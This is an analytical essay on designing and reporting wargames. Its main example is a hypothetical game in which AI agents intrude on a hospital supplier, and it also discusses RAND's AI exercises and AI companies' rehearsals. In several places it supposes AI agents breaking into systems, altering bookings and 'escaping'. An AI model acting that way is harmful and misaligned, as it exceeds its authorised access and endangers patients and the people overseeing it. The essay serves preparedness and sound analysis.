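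The organisers stated explicitly at the time that the scenario wasn't a prediction, but this evidently didn't prevent the rumour. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) repeated the disclaimer and added that the figures used to model the fictional virus didn't resemble those of the real one.

Some coincidences of this kind are unavoidable because designers choose threats that specialists consider plausible. But designers can avoid making the resemblance closer than necessary. NTI's 2021 exercise featured a hypothetical engineered strain of monkeypox that emerged in the fictional country of Brinia. When real monkeypox cases appeared in several countries in 2022, social media outlets noticed that the fictional outbreak had started at about the same time, and NTI's *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence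 Biological Threats* now carries a notice about it. Inventing the country hadn't helped much because the virus and the date still matched.

The hospital game should therefore count from "day one" instead of using calendar dates. The designers should keep dated drafts showing where each number came from, and prepare a short statement in case a real hospital supplier is attacked. The statement should list which details the designers invented and how the real event differs from the game. People will find it harder to believe if the ministry has been using the game to lobby for new powers. A mock news bulletin needs its label across the middle of the picture, where nobody can crop it out.

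### Who sees what

Publishing nothing would be the easiest way to avoid most of these problems, but then nobody outside could check the results. Outsiders had to wait 22 years to read even part of Van Riper's report on Millennium Challenge. A sponsor can also cite safety to keep embarrassing results secret. For example, if the ministry's own official caused the delay in every run, the ministry might call the notes hazardous to avoid releasing them.

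The designers can ask whether each item would help someone do harm and whether readers need it to check a conclusion. Most items are easy to classify. An engineer's idea for getting back into the network is dangerous and supports no conclusion, while readers need to know how many groups voted to disconnect, and that number is harmless. If an item is both risky and necessary, a few outside reviewers can examine it under a confidentiality agreement and report publicly on whether it supports the findings.

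| Material | Public | Reviewers | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, method, number of runs and players' professions | All | All | All |
| State sheet | Values that affect a conclusion | All | All |
| Role cards and AI prompts | After the last run, with a canary string | All | All |
| Rulings | Adjudication statement | Full log | Full log |
| Transcripts | Short extracts, labelled as fiction | All, without players' names | Extracts |
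| Weaknesses in real hospitals or plans | General description now, details after repair | Those that a conclusion depends on | All, immediately |
| Methods of attack | Nothing | A note that the specialist removed something | The same note |

The sponsor gets less detail than the reviewers about what players said, because a hospital director who knows that the ministry will read her exact words may defend her hospital instead of saying what she would do. Removing her name does little to hide who she is when each run has only one hospital director. Organizers should tell players before the first turn who will read which records.

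An outside reviewer, not the ministry, should make the final decision about what to withhold from the public. For each withheld item, the reviewer records the type of hazard and a date for reconsidering the decision. A weakness that the hospitals expect to repair in three months might get a date six months away. If they haven't repaired it by then, the reviewer has to weigh the danger of telling attackers against the chance that publicity will get it fixed.

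## What the results can justify

A reviewer who has read all the logs still has to judge whether the ministry's conclusions follow from them. Suppose the ministry's report on its eight runs draws the five conclusions in this table, each of which needs stronger support than the one above it.

| Kind of claim | In the hospital game | Support it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This issue can arise | Managers may not tell a hospital how long reconnection will take | One run with suitable players, in which the script left them free to tell her |
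| Players lacked a capability or plan | Hospitals have no practised way of running clinics on paper | Players who do the job in real life, and a check with the hospitals |
| A condition changed decisions | Groups disconnect more often if the agents still have access | Many runs, with random assignment of the condition |
| A policy works better | Patients are safer if the supplier can disconnect hospitals on its own authority | Many runs under each policy, and rulings on the outcome that rest on evidence from outside the game |
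| An event is likely | AI agents will probably break into a hospital supplier | Evidence from outside the game |

A single run can show that an issue can arise, because one example is enough. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls the knowledge games produce "indicative", meaning that it points to possibilities and some potential causes and effects. But the example has to come from the players, not from a defect in the game. If an umpire reads the wrong table and sinks a ship by mistake, the players' later decisions respond to that mistake. Players also take more risks than they would in real life, partly because nobody dies and nothing comes after the last turn. In Cold War games, players on the American side often lost groups of amphibious ships they had left in exposed positions. A hospital director who disconnects in the final turn never has to deal with the cancelled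 operations, so her decision is weaker evidence than the same decision in the first turn.

A missing plan that a game reveals is easier to confirm, because people can check for it outside the game. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state's emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally instead of expecting it to arrive. In another game, players discovered that none of the American armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault.

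Rubel gives less credit to events whose only data are the participants' remarks, which insiders call BOGSATs, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". By this standard, RAND's AI exercises and the European ones produced opinions, not game results. This matters little when the finding is that a plan is missing, but much more when participants recommend a shutdown, because nobody adjudicated its effects.

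A claim that one policy works better depends on the adjudicator as well as the players. Rubel warns that umpires who rule by judgement may work backwards from the situation required for the next stage of the game. Such a game can reveal defects in a plan, but it can't show who would win. A game with fixed rules can give better evidence of that, provided the rules match reality.

### What four runs can show

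All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might use. If a share *r* of all similar groups would want this, the chance that four groups in a row do is *r*<sup>4</sup>. The lower bound on *r* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$r = 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.47$$

RAND could therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 47 per cent of similar groups would want a shutdown in the same scenario. This is a much weaker claim than "every group wanted a shutdown" seems to imply, and a single group that didn't want one would lower the 47 per cent figure.

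| Runs | Lower bound if every run shows the behaviour | Lower bound if all but one do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 25% |
| 8 | 69% | 53% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

These figures are calculated as if the groups were a random sample playing an identical scenario, but RAND's groups varied widely and the scenario changed slightly between runs. Only one group consisted entirely of current or former officials, so a claim about officials is based on one run, and its lower bound is 5 per cent.

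Choosing which behaviour to count after the runs also weakens the result. Suppose the notetakers look for 20 unrelated behaviours, each of which 47 per cent of groups would show. On average, about one of the 20 will appear in all four runs by chance. The ministry should list the behaviours to count before the first run, and treat anything it notices later as a lead to follow up.

Counting how often a finding recurs across different games is worse. Rubel describes a large military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it emerged from separate wargames. But the organisation was counting experts' comments, and the same senior people repeated theirs at game after game. He also imagines two games in which several ships of one type are sunk. In the first, the designers are studying the ships' defences. In the second, they are studying how commanders handle reports, and the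 umpires sink ships to create something to report. Anyone who added up the losses would conclude that the ships were vulnerable, although the second game didn't test that.

### From "if" to "how likely"

However many runs the ministry pays for, they can't show whether AI agents will get into a hospital supplier in the first place. The probability that an intrusion seriously harms a patient in a given year is

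$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_i P(c_i) \times P(\text{harm} \mid c_i)$$

where each *c<sub>i</sub>* is a different starting condition, such as agents that can alter bookings or agents that can only read them. The vertical bar means "given". A game that stipulates a condition can inform only the second factor, which is the chance of harm once the condition holds.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that agents gain the power to alter bookings this year, and a 20 per cent chance that a patient then comes to serious harm. Multiplying the two gives a 0.4 per cent chance of serious harm this way, or one in 250. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of an intrusion that only lets agents read bookings, and a 2 per cent chance that this leads to harm, the total chance of harm rises to 0.5 per cent. An official who took the 20 per cent from the game and announced a one-in-five risk to patients this year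 would overstate the danger from altered bookings by a factor of fifty.

Even the 20 per cent would come only partly from the game. Suppose half the groups disconnect late, and records of past outages suggest that patients come to harm after 35 per cent of late disconnections and 5 per cent of prompt ones. Then

$$0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.20$$

The game supplied only the share of groups that disconnected late. If this happened in four of eight runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 84 per cent, which puts the chance of harm between 10 and 30 per cent.

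The 2 per cent has to come from other sources. The ministry could start with records of how often criminals break into comparable suppliers. Penetration tests could show how well this supplier's defences hold up, and contained tests of AI agents could show what the agents can do. Where records are lacking, forecasters can estimate the rest in steps. For example, a 20 per cent chance that anyone breaks in, a 20 per cent chance that the intruder is an AI agent and a 50 per cent chance that it can then alter bookings also multiply to 2 per cent.

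Forecasts of rare events can differ enormously. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) cites eight forecasters with excellent records who were asked in March 2022 to estimate the risk of dying in a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

In their own study, Kwong and colleagues asked 36 experts to estimate the chance that invented crises, which had already killed 25 people, would escalate from one threshold to the next, up to the use of nuclear weapons against an American state. The crisis was given, as in a wargame, but the experts still disagreed profoundly about what would follow. The researchers found the forecasts useful mainly for locating the sources of disagreement, such as which path to nuclear war is most likely. The ministry could do the same by publishing a range for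 its first factor and naming the step on which the forecasters differ most.

### Testing for built-in results

A result produced by the game's design may look like a discovery about the players. In 2000, the US Naval War College's annual Global War Game put commanders on the brink of a war in which they had to act fast to avoid catastrophic losses. A small group on the control team played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed it to decide quickly and aggressively. The commanders struck first and won overwhelmingly. The game's report praised the computer networks that let them act so fast. Rubel, who observed the game, considers that conclusion invalid because the simulated national leadership was so unrealistic. If real leaders had taken two days to authorise the strike, faster networks might have made no difference.

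To test for this, the designers should list the stipulations behind each finding and ask whether the finding would hold without them. If it would, the stipulations didn't produce it. Otherwise, the designers should ask whether the players could have acted differently with the stipulations in place. They need this second question because no finding from the hospital game would hold without the intrusion, even though the players make real choices about it.

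| Finding | Stipulation to remove | Would the finding survive? | If not, could the players have acted differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency players couldn't establish who had attacked | The attacker's identity is unknown | No | No, so it is a built-in result |
| Their advice depended on who had attacked | The attacker's identity is unknown | Probably | |
| European officials argued over acting against the AI developer | The state has backed the developer | Not in the same form | Yes, so it applies only to developers with state backing |
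| European officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis | The state has backed the developer | Yes | |
| Hospital managers didn't say how long reconnection would take | Only the managers know | No | Yes, so it applies only where the hospital doesn't know |

RAND withheld the origin of the attack in the first turn, so we can't learn anything about the players from their failure to identify the attacker. Their advice would probably have depended on who the attacker was even if RAND had named one, but players who discuss several possible attackers are only predicting how they would respond to each. To confirm that advice depends on the attacker, RAND would have to name different attackers to different groups and compare the groups' advice.

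The players' wish for faster attribution is harder to classify, because nobody would have asked for it if the scenario had named the attacker. The companies in the Hugging Face case needed nine days to work out whose agents were responsible, so the need may well be real, but the evidence for it comes from the incident, not the exercise.

The European exercises included the conflict over the state-backed developer by design, but the officials decided how to handle it. A Cabinet could have restricted the model at once, so its arguments about whether to do so are evidence about governments facing that conflict, though not about whether governments in general are reluctant to restrict AI companies. The missing threshold is a broader finding, because a Cabinet would need one no matter who made the model.

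### Games that look valid

Wargamers have no agreed test of validity. Rubel considers knowledge valid if it matches reality well enough to help solve a problem. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, calls wargames pseudo-experiments because they test a model of the world instead of the world itself. He judges them by their objectivity, rigour and usefulness, and considers a finding objective if it doesn't depend on one person's intuition. The ministry could check this by giving the same logs to two analysts and comparing their conclusions.

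A working group of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts, focused on how people run the game. Its report, *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), sets four conditions. The sponsor's objectives must suit a game and drive its design, the staff must run it as designed, the reporting must be honest and complete, and the sponsor must accept the game as valid. The group calls these necessary but insufficient. Acceptance is a poor test of truth, since a sponsor may accept a flattering game and reject a sound one.

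Peter Perla, a member of the group, applies social science's distinction between internal and external validity to games. A game with detailed models and expert players may have internal validity because it represents one situation well, but lack external validity because its results depend too heavily on those models and players to apply elsewhere. Perla adds that a game can be useful even if every run goes differently, because the differences may reveal which factors matter. If every run goes the same way, someone still has to find out why before treating the result as a fact about the world.

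Judging each conclusion separately is simpler than calling a whole game valid or invalid. The hospital game could provide good evidence about whether managers are candid with hospitals, but none about how often gangs attack hospitals.

Downes-Martin and colleagues argue that the opposite of a valid and useful game is one that looks valid and leads its sponsor into a bad decision. They take three warning signs from research on scientific fraud: the people involved think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce the result exactly. They stress that these signs don't prove deception. A wargame would show all three if the ministry behind it wanted new powers, an official's promotion depended on the project, and the game was too expensive to repeat.

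Half the group worked out how someone might rig a game. The methods include setting objectives so general that they hide the intended result, letting the sponsor lead the players' side, and omitting inconvenient events from the report. To counter this, the group recommends setting up an independent review board that can reject assumptions and putting the sponsor on the adversary's team. One member, Merle Robinson, estimates that the group's suggestions would add about 20 per cent to the time and cost of developing a game.

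Even an honest game can persuade people of more than its results support. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, argue that players live through a story and make decisions in it, so it affects them more like real experience than a book or film does. They value games for this reason but warn that the effect can be "for good or ill". Some of their evidence is slight. In one experiment, which they admit doesn't prove much, students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president, as if the story had briefly made them doubt it.

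Bill Clinton was so alarmed by *The Cobra Event*, a novel about biological terrorism, that he asked intelligence experts to assess its credibility. In March 1998 the White House ran a wargame on the same subject. After a special cabinet meeting in April, Clinton asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. The money may have been well spent, but he could not have learned from either the novel or the wargame how likely an attack was.

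Perla thinks a game has more influence on people who have little real experience of its subject. Hardly anyone has had to respond to an attack by AI agents, so most players will have nothing to compare the game with. The ministry can measure the effect by asking players to estimate the chance of such an intrusion before the briefing and again after the debrief. If the median estimate rises from 2 to 10 per cent and nobody has introduced new facts about real attacks, the increase shows how persuasive the game was.

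Sponsors can also ignore a game that should have changed their minds. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the staff of the Japanese Combined Fleet gamed their plan, and the umpires revived an aircraft carrier that American bombers had sunk. Rubel defends this decision, which historians often cite as a sign of arrogance, because the sinking came from an improbable dice roll for bombers that seldom hit ships. He is more troubled that the planners seem to have ignored a question about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet while it was raiding Midway. They didn't even add searches where the carriers might be waiting.

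### The AI companies' rehearsals

The exercises that Curi reported in October 2026 show why it matters what kind of claim is made. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn against them after a catastrophe. They thought the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, power or water. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios to be prepared and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

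According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. Lawson sees such scenarios as attempts to persuade Congress, compares them to other corporate research that doubles as marketing, and argues that appeals to fear often backfire. Lawson's earlier essay, *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (2026), contends that stories of technological doom helped distract the United States in the late 1990s from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism.

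His criticism is strong against anyone who uses the exercises as evidence that a catastrophe is coming. Real incidents are better evidence. Curi also describes a recent campaign in which one attacker allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The campaign is some evidence of what attackers can now do, although stealing customers' data is far from shutting down a country's banks.

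But a company that wants to influence Congress may still need a plan for a disaster. Lawson doesn't dispute the value of planning, and an event doesn't have to be likely to be worth planning for. Suppose a yearly drill would halve the 20 per cent chance of harm in the hospital example. If the chance of intrusion is 2 per cent a year, the drill would prevent harm in about one year out of 500. If the ministry would pay $100 million to be certain of preventing such harm, the drill is worth up to $200,000 a year. If the chance of intrusion is only 0.2 per cent, it is worth up to $20,000. The value of some preparations depends much less on this estimate. Printed theatre lists, for example, also help hospitals during an ordinary computer failure.

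The results don't establish whether a drill really would halve the harm. Perla and McGrady credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the Pacific war. They also mention a game that the Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004, which didn't seem to help the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina the following year.

Outsiders can't judge how well the AI companies' exercises prepare the companies, because the results haven't been published. Rehearsing what to tell Congress tests a different plan from rehearsing how to stop escaped agents. A list of what each company changed after its exercise, such as who can halt a test at night, would be better evidence of preparedness than a description of the scenario.

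### A reporting checklist

A carefully worded conclusion from the hospital game might read: "If only the supplier knows how long reconnection takes, its managers may not tell the hospitals. This happened in five of eight runs, so we estimate that it would happen in at least 29 per cent of similar groups." The ministry's report should do the following so that readers can check such a statement. Several items are based on questions that Bill Simpson, another member of the Military Operations Research Society's group, would ask of any game report.

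1. State the question, who paid for the game and what the sponsor planned to do with the answer.
2. List the facts that the designers stipulated and every change they made between runs.
3. Give the number of players in each run and how many of them do the job in real life.
4. For each behaviour, give the number of runs in which it appeared, the lower bound, and whether the designers had decided to count it before play began.
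5. Say which of the five kinds of claim each conclusion makes.
6. Name the stipulations that each conclusion needs, and put an "if" in front of any conclusion that wouldn't survive without them.
7. Attach the adjudication statement.
8. Separate what the players decided from what they said, and both from the analysts' own opinions.
9. Include minority views and any result that the sponsor disliked.
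10. Give a source outside the game for any statement about how likely the event is. If there is no such source, say so.
11. Say who had the final word on the text. Simpson would give it to the organisation that ran the game.
12. For each conclusion, describe what evidence would show that it is wrong and who could collect it.
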